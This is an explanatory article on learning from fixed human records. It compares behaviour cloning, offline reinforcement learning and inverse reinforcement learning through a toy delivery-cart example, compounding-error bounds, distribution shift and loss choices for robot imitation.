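# Learning from fixed human data: imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning compared

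## Three ways to learn from a fixed record of human behaviour

Learning from fixed human data is the machine-learning problem of using existing recordings of people doing a task, with no chance to make more, to try to build a program that can do the task or to work out what the people wanted. The recordings might be hospital treatment histories, logs of customer-service chats or recordings of drivers. There are three main ways to learn from them. Imitation learning copies the people's actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning ("cloning" for short), trains a program to predict what the person did in each situation, and the program then acts on its predictions. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses scores in the record to look for behaviour that would score higher than the people did. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) infers a reward function, a numerical statement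 of what the people were trying to achieve, which a program can then pursue by its own methods.

The right method depends first on what the record contains. Offline RL has nothing to maximise if the record has no scores. Cloning copies what people did, so if they were unskilled it reproduces an unskilled performance, even when the record includes scores.

### The Markov decision process

All three methods describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the task is in some state s, which for a driver would be the position and speed of the car and of the traffic around it. The person or program picks an action a. The task then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), called the transition function. It also yields a reward r(s, a), a number that is higher for better outcomes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process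 also includes a probability distribution over starting states. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one run.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task once, stored as a sequence of states and actions. Often the log contains less than the person could see, so it stores observations instead of full states. A policy can recover some of the missing information by using past observations as well as the latest one.

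The usual measure of a policy is its expected return J(π), the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … averaged over many runs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) treats 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Work on imitation often fixes the horizon H and drops the discount. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, prefers this for tasks with a known end because discounting favours early rewards.

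The Q-value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the total future reward to expect after taking a in s and following π from then on. It obeys a recursion:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here E stands for the average over next states s′, drawn from T, and next actions a′, drawn from π. The Q-values of the best possible policy obey the same recursion with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

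Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

A program that has Q\* needs nothing else in order to act well: in each state it takes the action with the highest value.

### A cart with two docks

A small delivery problem illustrates these terms. A cart starts at dock A or dock B. At either dock it can go forward to a junction J, or reverse, which ends the run with a reward of 0. At J it can go left and deliver the parcel for a reward of 1, or go right or straight, which both end the run with a reward of 0. The horizon is 2, so no discount is necessary. The state at J does not record which dock the cart came from.

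People have driven the cart ten times.

| Start | Number of runs | Action at the dock | Action at J | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | forward | right | 0 |
| B | 5 | forward | left | 1 |

Nobody went straight at J or reversed out of a dock. In use, the cart will always start at A. The programmer has the ten runs but not the rules in the previous paragraph.

### What "fixed" rules out

Ordinary reinforcement learning repeats a loop in which the current policy acts, the results are added to the data, and training updates the policy. A program that overrates an action will sooner or later try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem by removing data collection from this loop. The dataset stays fixed throughout training, and the policy acts only after training ends. The paper distinguishes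 this from "off-policy" reinforcement learning, a wider term for any method that can learn from data gathered by another policy. Most off-policy methods keep gathering new data while they learn.

A learner with only a fixed record also cannot ask the demonstrator new questions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) distinguishes offline imitation, which has only logged runs, from online imitation, in which the learner runs its own policy and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, works this way. The labels cover states the learner reaches by mistake, which the expert's own runs may never visit. Such help is often expensive or impossible to get, and the people in historical records may no longer be available.

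An algorithm learning from a fixed dataset cannot explore. If the data contain no high-reward behaviour, the algorithm may be unable to discover it, and Levine and colleagues simply assume that the data cover enough of this behaviour to make learning feasible.

Outside knowledge, such as a map, a simulator or a law of physics, adds information without new trials, so it counts as an input when it is available. Inverse RL in particular has relied on such knowledge from the start.

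### Inputs, outputs and assumptions

Cloning needs only states and actions. The simplest version picks, from a set of candidate policies, the one that disagrees with the recorded actions at the fewest steps. The cart's programmer could clone from the table above without its last column. The theory assumes that the set contains a policy that acts as the demonstrator does, a condition called "realizability", but not that the demonstrator acts well. Foster and colleagues measure success by the shortfall J(demonstrator) − J(clone), on a reward that the learner never sees. A clone with zero shortfall against a person who succeeds in 60% of runs also succeeds in 60% of runs, so anyone who uses cloning in practice assumes that the demonstrator is worth copying.

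The record contains no actions for a clone to copy in a state that nobody visited. Kumar and colleagues analyse a clone that copies the recorded action frequencies in visited states, so that an action taken on three of four visits gets probability 0.75, and picks an action uniformly at random in all other states. A neural network would instead apply what it learned from similar-looking states, which may or may not be right.

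Offline RL needs the reward and the next state at each step as well. It also produces a policy, but one trained to maximise return, so it may outperform the people in the record. This requires estimating what would have happened had people acted differently, which is possible only if the data cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Kumar and colleagues measure this coverage with a single number, C\*. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of the share of steps that the best policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the record. If the best policy spends 20% of its steps on a pair that makes up 2% of the record, C\* is at least 10. If the pair is missing from the record, C\* is infinite. A value of 1 means that the record comes from the best policy. Even a faultless demonstrator can leave a record with C\* above 1, because the starting states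 may change between recording and use, as they do for the cart.

In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Bounds in terms of C\* have since provided one for idealised problems with finitely many states. C\* is still of limited practical use, because computing it requires knowing the best policy, which is what practitioners are trying to find.

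The rewards have to measure what the user cares about, and the record has to include whatever affected both the actions and the results. Shao gives the example of airline ticket sales, where prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. If the record omits the season, a learner may infer that higher prices cause higher sales, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Inverse RL infers a reward function from recorded states, actions and next states, without recorded rewards. The actions alone are not enough for this. It also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward leads to their actions, including their mistakes. A common choice model is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). A person who follows this rule when choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if their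 Q-values differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. Inverse RL can apply the rule in reverse to infer differences in Q-value from how often the person chose each action.

The other is knowledge of how actions change states. A Q-value combines the reward for an action with the value of the state it leads to, so the same choice could reflect a preference for the action or for its consequences. Separating the two requires the transition function and the discount factor. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the system's dynamics in the definition of the problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require a decision process that is fully specified except for the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can solve it for any reward they try. A practitioner who has only a log must estimate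 the transitions from it, and the log has no data on actions that nobody took. For the cart, the ten runs don't show where "straight" leads, though a plan of the junction would. Even with perfect knowledge of the transitions, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function, and getting a policy from it still requires planning or reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng justify learning the reward first by calling it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They point out that following an expert's recorded path on a motorway would fail because the traffic is different every time, while the expert's trade-offs between speed, distance and lane changes still apply. Their algorithm, though, guarantees only a policy that performs about as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward, and it may never find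 that reward. In other uses, the reward itself is the goal. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a marketing analyst who has customers' purchase histories and wants to learn their preferences in order to predict how they will respond to a new offer.

| | Behaviour cloning | Offline RL | Inverse RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the record | states, actions | states, actions, rewards, next states | states, actions, next states |
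| Needed from elsewhere | a set of candidate policies broad enough to include the demonstrator's | nothing more, if the recorded reward measures the real goal | a choice model, a discount factor and the transitions, unless the log is rich enough to estimate them |
| Output | a policy | a policy | a reward function; a policy only after a further step |
| Main assumption | the demonstrator is worth copying | the record covers good behaviour | people choose roughly as the choice model has it |
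| What success looks like | the demonstrator's level of performance | better performance than the demonstrator's, within what the record covers | a goal that still applies when conditions change |

### Origins

The three methods developed separately. Histories of cloning usually start with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on human driving. Each image was paired with the steering curve that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had the network learn from the camera image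 and the driver's steering while a person drove. About five minutes of this were enough for the network to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Ng and Russell developed inverse RL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and gave three algorithms, two for when the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded runs. Economists had already been working on much the same problem for over a decade. In their "dynamic discrete choice" models, which go back to work by John Rust in 1987, a person maximises reward plus a random private shock to the appeal of each option. Machine learning researchers derived the softmax rule differently, by assuming that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models predict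 the same choices, so it is impossible to tell them apart from a log of states, actions and next states.

Offline RL is the newest of the three names, but the practice is older. In the 2000s researchers called it batch reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues dropped that term because "batch" also describes methods that update a model on one block of data and then collect another, whereas offline RL collects no new data.

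### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy encounters or considers. It causes problems for behavioural cloning and offline RL at different stages and through different quantities.

During training, every state a clone encounters comes from the record. Once the clone starts to act, its own actions determine which states come next, and a slightly wrong action can lead to a state that no demonstrator ever visited. Pomerleau warned in the first ALVINN paper that a network learning from a human driver also needs examples of getting back to the centre of the road after a mistake. A good driver stays in the centre and so never provides them. In the later paper, software created the missing examples by shifting each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to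 the right, and adjusting the steering direction to match. Each image thus gave 15 training examples, 14 of them from positions that the van had never been in. This method needs no data beyond the fixed record, but it depends on knowing how a road looks from a metre to the side and how to steer there, and comparable knowledge is available for few other tasks.

In offline RL the problem starts earlier, during training. The recursion for Q\* calculates the value of a recorded action using the best action in the next state, chosen from all the actions available there, whether or not anyone took them. To value "forward" at dock A, the cart's programmer needs the highest Q-value among the three actions at J. The record contains no result for one of them, "straight", but a neural network will still output a number for it.

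These estimates tend to be too high, because selecting the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low with equal chance. The highest estimate is then 0.8 in all but about one case in a thousand. Training passes this inflated value back to the preceding state, and then to the one before it. An online learner would try the action and correct its estimate. Levine and colleagues explain that an offline learner cannot do this, so the error builds up with every round of training. They count this among the largest obstacles to using such methods on fixed data.

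Unfamiliar states do no harm during training, which computes values only at states in the record. They matter once the finished policy runs, so offline RL faces two problems, unfamiliar states and untried actions. One protection is to keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. Another is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that have little data. Staying close is a drawback when the recorded behaviour is poor, because every policy near it may be much worse than the best one the data could support. Inverse RL also has the problem of untried actions when it computes Q-values from a log, because the softmax rule compares each recorded action with all the alternatives, including those nobody tried.

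The two kinds of shift also differ in how easy they are to notice. If a task's total reward cannot exceed 1, a Q-value of 5 is plainly wrong, and a practitioner can see it during training. Cloning gives no comparable warning, because its error rate is measured on recorded states and can be very low even for a driving policy that drifts off the road within a minute.

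## How copying errors grow over a run

A clone's first mistake can take it outside the recorded states, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this growth of errors over a run compounding error. If the error grows quickly with the horizon H, a clone that succeeds at a 20-step task may fail at a 500-step one. Published results range from no growth to exponential growth.

### The quadratic bound

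*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result, that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon H. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, so a whole run is worth at most H. Let e be the clone's error rate, meaning the fraction of the demonstrator's steps at which the clone would pick a different action. A practitioner can estimate e by testing the clone on recorded runs held back from training.

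Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the error rate at that step. After the mistake there is no guarantee. The clone may be in a state that is missing from the record, and in the worst case it loses every point from step t onwards, which is H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

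expected loss ≤ e₁·H + e₂·(H − 1) + … + e_H·1 ≤ H·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H) = e·H²

One factor of H is the number of chances to slip, and the other is the number of points that a slip can cost.

A clone that makes a mistake on 1% of steps (e = 0.01), independently each time, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of making at least one mistake in a 100-step task. If it never recovers from a mistake, it earns the point at step t only when its first t actions were all correct, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Its expected score is then about 63 points out of 100, a loss of about 37. If it loses only one point per mistake and then continues as before, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01, or 1 point. Both cases are consistent with 99% accuracy on held-out recordings, so that accuracy alone doesn't show which loss to expect.

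The bound e·H² comes to 100 points in this example, which is uninformative because a run is worth only 100. The quadratic growth is easier to see when slips are rare. With e = 0.001 and no recovery, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 points over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

### Recoverability and DAgger

The gap between losing 37 points and losing 1 depends on recoverability. The usual measure, μ, is the most return that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Formally, it is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the Q-value of the demonstrator's action and that of the alternative, with both Q-values assuming that the demonstrator acts from then on. A good driver loses almost nothing by drifting half a metre in a wide lane, so μ is small there, but on a mountain road without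 a barrier it can be close to H.

If each disagreement lowers the score by at most μ, the expected loss over a run is at most μ·e′·H, where e′ is the clone's error rate in the states it reaches itself and H is the horizon. With μ = 1, e′ = 0.01 and H = 100, this bound is the 1 point from above, and it grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square.

A fixed record is enough to estimate e but not e′. The definition of μ also assumes that the demonstrator does the recovering. A clone may therefore struggle to recover in a task where a person recovers easily, if the record contains no examples of recovery for it to copy.

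DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") can make e′ small by having an expert label the states that the clone reaches. After each round, the learner adds the newly labelled states to the demonstrations and trains a new clone on all of the data. The new clone therefore trains on states from the distribution it will face in use, which *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives as the main difference between interactive and offline imitation. A low training error then implies a low e′.

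Before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell proposed two interactive algorithms that begin by executing the expert's policy and slowly switch to the learned one. One of them, forward training, learns a separate policy for each step of the run. Each policy trains on the states that the earlier policies lead to, according to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018). Ross and Bagnell reported better performance from their algorithms in two video games. The learner copied a human player in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program in Mario Bros.

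None of these methods works with a fixed record alone. With a simulator, researchers could run the unfinished clone, but the new states would still need labels. Pomerleau could calculate the labels for the shifted road images, but few tasks allow this.

### When a longer run does no harm

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for interactive methods, but it holds the error rate e fixed while H grows. Foster, Block and Misra considered the case where the number of recorded runs, n, is fixed instead. Longer runs then give the clone more chances to make a mistake, but they also provide more training data for detecting that a candidate policy is wrong.

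Suppose a candidate policy errs on 1% of steps. In a task of 100 steps, it would differ from the recorded actions at least once in 63% of runs, so a few runs would be enough to rule it out. In a task of 1,000 steps, the same number of runs would rule out a candidate that errs on only 0.1% of steps. The error rate of the remaining candidates therefore falls roughly as 1/H, where H is the number of steps, which cancels one of the two factors of H in the bound.

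Foster and colleagues' proof relies on training the clone with the logarithmic loss, or log-loss, which is −log π(a | s) for each recorded action a. The loss is 0.11 if the clone gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. Over a whole run, the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone would have chosen all of the recorded actions. Minimising log-loss therefore fits the clone to whole runs, even though the loss is calculated one step at a time.

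Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting guarantee. It concerns the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the clone's runs and the demonstrator's. If the set Π of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ this distance is at most:

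2·log(|Π|/δ) / n

The bound on this distance does not depend on the length of a run. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most that distance. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.4%, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The expected loss is then at most 3.4% of R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. More generally, it is of order R·log|Π|/n, which depends on the horizon H through R and log|Π|. R is H if every step can earn a point, and 1 if only the final outcome earns a point. log|Π| does not have to grow with H if the clone uses one policy with the same parameters at every step, but it grows in proportion to H if the clone learns a separate policy for each step. Foster and colleagues' rates for a demonstrator who does not vary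 are as follows, leaving out constants.

| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One point for the whole run | 1/n | H/n |
| Up to one point per step | H/n | H²/n |

The H² rate remains in one case, where no algorithm can improve on it in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, with S states and unrelated decisions at each step, the worst-case loss is at least of order S·H²/n. This holds even if the learner can query the expert while acting, because in some tasks one mistake adds loss for the rest of the run. For shared policies, Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, online imitation has no better worst-case guarantee than cloning with log-loss. DAgger's advantage depends on the task being recoverable, or on some other favourable structure.

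People do not always act the same way in the same state, and the guarantee for a variable demonstrator is weaker. The loss, as a share of R, is then bounded by the Hellinger distance rather than its square, though the horizon still does not appear in the bound. In the example above, the bound rises from 3.4% to 18%, and bringing it back down to 3.4% would take about 30,000 runs instead of 1,000.

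Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in an Atari game. With the number of recorded runs fixed, the clone's shortfall did not grow as the runs became longer. The experiments met the theory's main assumption by design, because the demonstrators were neural networks that the clones could represent, but a record of human behaviour may not meet it.

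### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

The assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy can be wrong, which researchers call misspecification. The person may have seen things that are missing from the log, or remembered events from earlier in the run while the clone receives only the present state. The model may also be too small to represent what the person did.

A small example shows how it brings the horizon back. Suppose that training can choose between just two policies in a task of 100 steps:

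- Policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000. The remaining run involves a situation that A cannot represent, and A gives each of the recorded actions in it a probability of 0.01.
- Policy B gives the recorded action a probability of 0.996 at every step of every run.

A is a much better copy than B, since it goes wrong in only about one run in 1,000, while B makes at least one mistake in 33% of runs. But in A's one bad run, its log-loss is 4.6 at each of 100 steps, which averages 0.46 per run across all the recorded runs. B's average is 0.40, so minimizing log-loss in training selects B.

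Once A has lost a run, log-loss adds a penalty at every remaining step, even though the user loses that run only once. If the horizon doubles to 200 steps, the average log-loss doubles for both A and B, and training still selects B, even though B now slips in 55% of runs and A still goes wrong in one in 1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this happens in general. They study the ratio between the squared Hellinger distance a method achieves and the smallest that any policy in Π can achieve. For log-loss training, this ratio can grow in proportion to H, even when every policy in Π gives every action a reasonable probability. The ratio can be infinite if some policies give recorded actions a probability of zero, because a single such action rules out an otherwise excellent policy.

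Rohatgi and colleagues show that the record contains enough information to do better. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator keeps the ratio below a constant whatever the horizon, but it requires solving a min-max optimisation problem that is impractical for ordinary models. They also modify log-loss so that its worst case is roughly proportional to H. This version uses the demonstrator's probability for each action, which is available when one program copies another but not when the record only shows what a person did.

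Going much further is hard for any practical method. Every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used by online imitation algorithms, has a ratio of at least order H. For a simple class of sequence models, the researchers proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better. When there are only two possible actions, extra computation can reduce the ratio to about H/K for any constant K, which still grows linearly with H.

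In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in experiments. They trained expert programs with access to the simulator's full state to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. They then trained clones that received only the three most recent observations. These do not always reveal the state, so the clones could not match the experts exactly, however much data they had.

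The team varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep each run's total between 0 and 1. With a shared policy and no misspecification, the shortfall should then have stayed flat. It rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger, probably because DAgger's clones had learned to recover from mistakes. Song and colleagues contrast this with Foster's results in similar tasks and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. Their contrast is between two sets of experiments, neither of which switched misspecification on and off, and the demonstrators in both were programs. But human records often lack something that the person could see, so they are closer to Song's setting than to Foster's.

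### Continuous actions

In all of these results, error is measured by the number of steps at which the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, or by an equivalent distance. Counting works for words, chess moves or a choice between two treatments. It fails for a steering angle, because a clone almost never matches the demonstrator's angle exactly, even when it is very close.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) use smooth functions of one variable to illustrate the problem. A learner with n noise-free examples can get within about 1/n of the right answer, but with probability 1 its answer is not exactly right. That makes e equal to 1, so neither the quadratic bound nor Foster's guarantee is useful. Rounding the actions to a limited set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces its own error,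 which can also grow.

With continuous actions, the size of the errors matters, along with whether they shrink or grow from one step to the next. Control theorists call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance fades by at least a constant factor at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can be unsafe even in a system that is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it.

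Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. A numerical version has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and a control that can push on each. With uₓ and u_y for the two pushes, the systems are:

- System 1: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + uₓ, and next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + u_y
- System 2: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + uₓ, and next y = 0.2y + u_y

Both systems return to zero if left undisturbed. In system 1, x tends to grow by 40% per step, but a positive x lowers y, which then brings x back down.

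In both systems, the demonstrator's push on x includes −0.6y, which cancels the influence of y and keeps x at exactly zero once it is there. The demonstrator also responds to x itself, with −1.4x in system 1 and +0.9x in system 2. Because x stays at zero in the recorded runs, this response is always zero, and the two systems produce identical records.

A clone that copies the recorded behaviour will also apply −0.6y, which in system 1 removes the pull that kept x under control. The clone must then add its own response, a·x, and the record doesn't show what a should be. Each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. For x to shrink, a must be between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies the size of x by 1.15 per step in either system, and an error of 0.001 grows to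 more than 1 in 50 steps.

The full construction adds a region of starting states where the right first action is a complicated function that the clone can learn only approximately, which causes the initial error in x. Because both systems are stable, the clone could prevent this error from growing by applying no control, but it would then differ greatly from the demonstrator in states that the record covers.

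From this, Simchowitz and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss in use, proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. The theorem covers every "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state, ignores the past, and adds the same kind of randomness everywhere. If the system is unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, the growth can be as fast as 2ᴴ, and no policy can avoid it.

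Switching from cloning to another method of learning from the same record does not help, because the theorem restricts the kind of policy the learner ends up with but not how it processes the data. Offline RL would also have the recorded rewards, but these are identical for every demonstrator run in both systems, so they cannot be used to tell which system is the real one. Inverse RL without new trials does not help either, because even a perfect statement of the goal would leave the right response to x unknown. The result applies only to records of expert behaviour. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much data offline RL would need when the record includes poor runs, which might show what happens when x is not zero.

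The difficulty disappears if the learner has information about how the system works. With information identifying the system as system 1, it could consider only policies that keep system 1 stable. Abbeel and Ng's version of inverse RL assumes this kind of information is available, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Varied data can also prevent exponential growth. If the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction, x will sometimes differ from zero and the record will show how the demonstrator responds. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the loss from plain cloning then grows at most in proportion to H, provided that the demonstrator's control is stable and the clone is accurate enough on the recorded states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding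 noise to the expert's actions during recording can provide the necessary variety. Nobody can add this noise to an existing record, but an unsteady human demonstrator may have supplied some variety, so a very consistent expert's record may be less useful for cloning.

More complex policies can also prevent exponential error growth in some systems. A policy with memory could use the change in x over the first two steps to identify which system it was in and respond correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking, predicting several actions and executing them without observing the state in between, prevents exponential error growth when the system is stable on its own.

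Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on their system. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while the error when the clones controlled the system rose. Ordinary cloning did worse than random actions, which left the system's natural stability intact. Because the team built the system to be difficult, the experiment cannot show how often real tasks behave this way. It does show that a practitioner who watches only the held-out error can miss the failure.

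### Which assumption separates the results

These theorems are compatible because they differ on whether the clone, given enough recorded runs, can reproduce the demonstrator's actions exactly through almost every run. It can when the actions come from a limited set and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. The clone then rarely leaves the states the demonstrator visits, so how badly it would act elsewhere matters little. In this case Foster's guarantee applies, and the number of recorded runs matters more than their length.

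If the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the expert's policy, some error remains at each step however many runs the record contains, and a longer run has more steps at which that error can cause a failure. When actions are continuous, the clone's actions always differ slightly from the expert's. Whether these small errors grow depends on how the clone acts in states close to the recorded ones, which a record of near-perfect runs may not cover.

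When a clone fails to copy the expert exactly, recoverability determines how much a mistake hurts performance if the clone's next actions are good. DAgger can teach a clone those actions by asking the expert. A clone trained only on a fixed record can learn them only if the people recorded sometimes went off course and recovered.

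## Training a policy to copy human demonstrations

To train a clone, a practitioner has to choose a loss, the type and size of the model, how many actions it predicts at once, how much of the past it receives and when to stop training. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from robotics, where a person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and commands many times per second.

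### How human demonstrations differ from scripted ones

Researchers often test cloning on program-generated runs because they are easy to produce in any quantity. Such tests can mislead if people behave differently from the programs. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) suggests several differences. People keep to narrow paths, while programmers often add random noise to scripted runs to spread them out. A person's successive actions are strongly correlated and depend on earlier events as well as the current state. People also use different strategies for the same task, such as gripping an object from different sides, and some work faster than others.

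A demonstrator's action can depend on the past. In a drawer-opening task, for example, the person moves the robot's gripper down to the handle, closes it, waits for several steps and then pulls. Nothing in the camera image changes during the wait, so a policy that receives only the latest image has no information about how long the gripper has waited. It can only learn to pull with some probability at each step.

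Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks whose scripts imitate these properties. For each run, a script draws random waypoints and joins them with smooth curves, and it sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. One graphics chip can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on new runs indefinitely, and researchers can test whether cloning fails because of a shortage of data. The scripts only approximate people, but the distribution of their actions is closer to that of human actions than in earlier scripts, and they reproduce several puzzling results from human data.

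### The loss

When there are only a few possible actions, the usual loss is the log-loss, and the clone learns how often people took each action. In the cart example, five of the ten runs turn left at the junction J and five turn right. If p is the clone's probability of turning left, its average loss at J is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. In use, the cart starts at dock A, goes forward to J and turns left half the time, so it delivers 50% of parcels. The people who started at A delivered none. The clone does better than they did only because it has no information at J about which dock the cart started from, so it also copies the left turns of the people who started at B.

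For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the simplest clone outputs a single action. Training usually minimises the squared difference between this output and the recorded action, so the best output is the average of the recorded actions. Suppose the cart's steering is −1 for left, 0 for straight and +1 for right, and half the recorded actions are left and half are right. An output g has an average squared error of ½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1, which is smallest at g = 0. The clone therefore drives straight on, although no demonstrator did, and fails to make a delivery.

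Another possible loss is the absolute difference, which the median minimises. This doesn't help at J, because every output from −1 to 1 has the same average error of 1. But if six of the ten people had turned left, the median would be −1, a proper left turn, while the average would be −0.2.

Neither squared error nor absolute error is the better loss on every task. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trained a large pretrained robot model on Libero, a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. On Libero-10, a group of ten tasks, the model succeeded 78.0% of the time with squared error and 62.4% with absolute error. On Libero-Object, another group, it succeeded 92.6% of the time with squared error and 95.2% with absolute error.

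### Models that can represent several actions

Diffusion and flow models avoid averaging demonstrated actions by turning random noise into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions. A diffusion model does this by removing the noise in steps until an action is left.

A flow model learns which direction to move in. For each training example, the program draws a noise value z from a bell curve and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the recorded action a:

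I = t·a + (1 − t)·z

The network receives I, t and the observation and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To choose an action, the program draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Pan and colleagues did this in nine steps.

The network still minimises a squared error, so it predicts an average direction, but this average depends on where the point is. Suppose the cart is at J and the point has reached 0.3 at t = 0.5. It could have come from a right turn with z = −0.4 or a left turn with z = 1.6. The noise value closer to zero is more common, so the right turn has a probability of 77%, and the average direction is about +0.47, towards the right. An ideal flow model takes every positive starting value to +1 and every negative one to −1. The cart then turns left half the time, as it does with log-loss.

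This ability has long been the standard explanation for the success of diffusion and flow models in robotics. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks by giving single-output models the same network designs as the flow models. The single-output models came within 5% of the flow models' success on all but a few tasks, mainly those requiring high precision. On one of these, Tool Hang, flow models succeeded in 78% of trials and single-output models in 58%.

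Several checks suggest that even there the advantage does not come from representing alternative actions. When the team drew many actions from the flow model in situations with more than one reasonable action, such as pushing a T-shaped block that could go either way, the actions formed a single cluster. Averaging actions would fail at the cart's junction, but averaging 64 of the model's actions lowered success on Tool Hang only from 80% to 76%. When the team replaced the human demonstrations with runs from a policy that always chose the same action in a given situation, flow models still led by a smaller margin, 72% to 64%.

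Pan and colleagues think the alternative actions disappear because there are few demonstrations and each observation contains many numbers. Two people rarely face nearly identical observations and act differently, so a model can learn to switch sharply between actions as the observation changes. The cart is always in the same state at J, so it isolates the problem unusually well.

The benefit of flow models on precise tasks seems to come from correcting a first guess. Pan and colleagues built a policy that guesses an action in one pass and corrects it in a second. In training, the second pass receives the recorded action mixed with 10% noise and learns to restore the original. In use, it receives the first guess multiplied by 0.9 instead. This policy matched the flow models, even though it always gives the same action for the same observation. Versions with only the noise or only the second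 pass did not match them.

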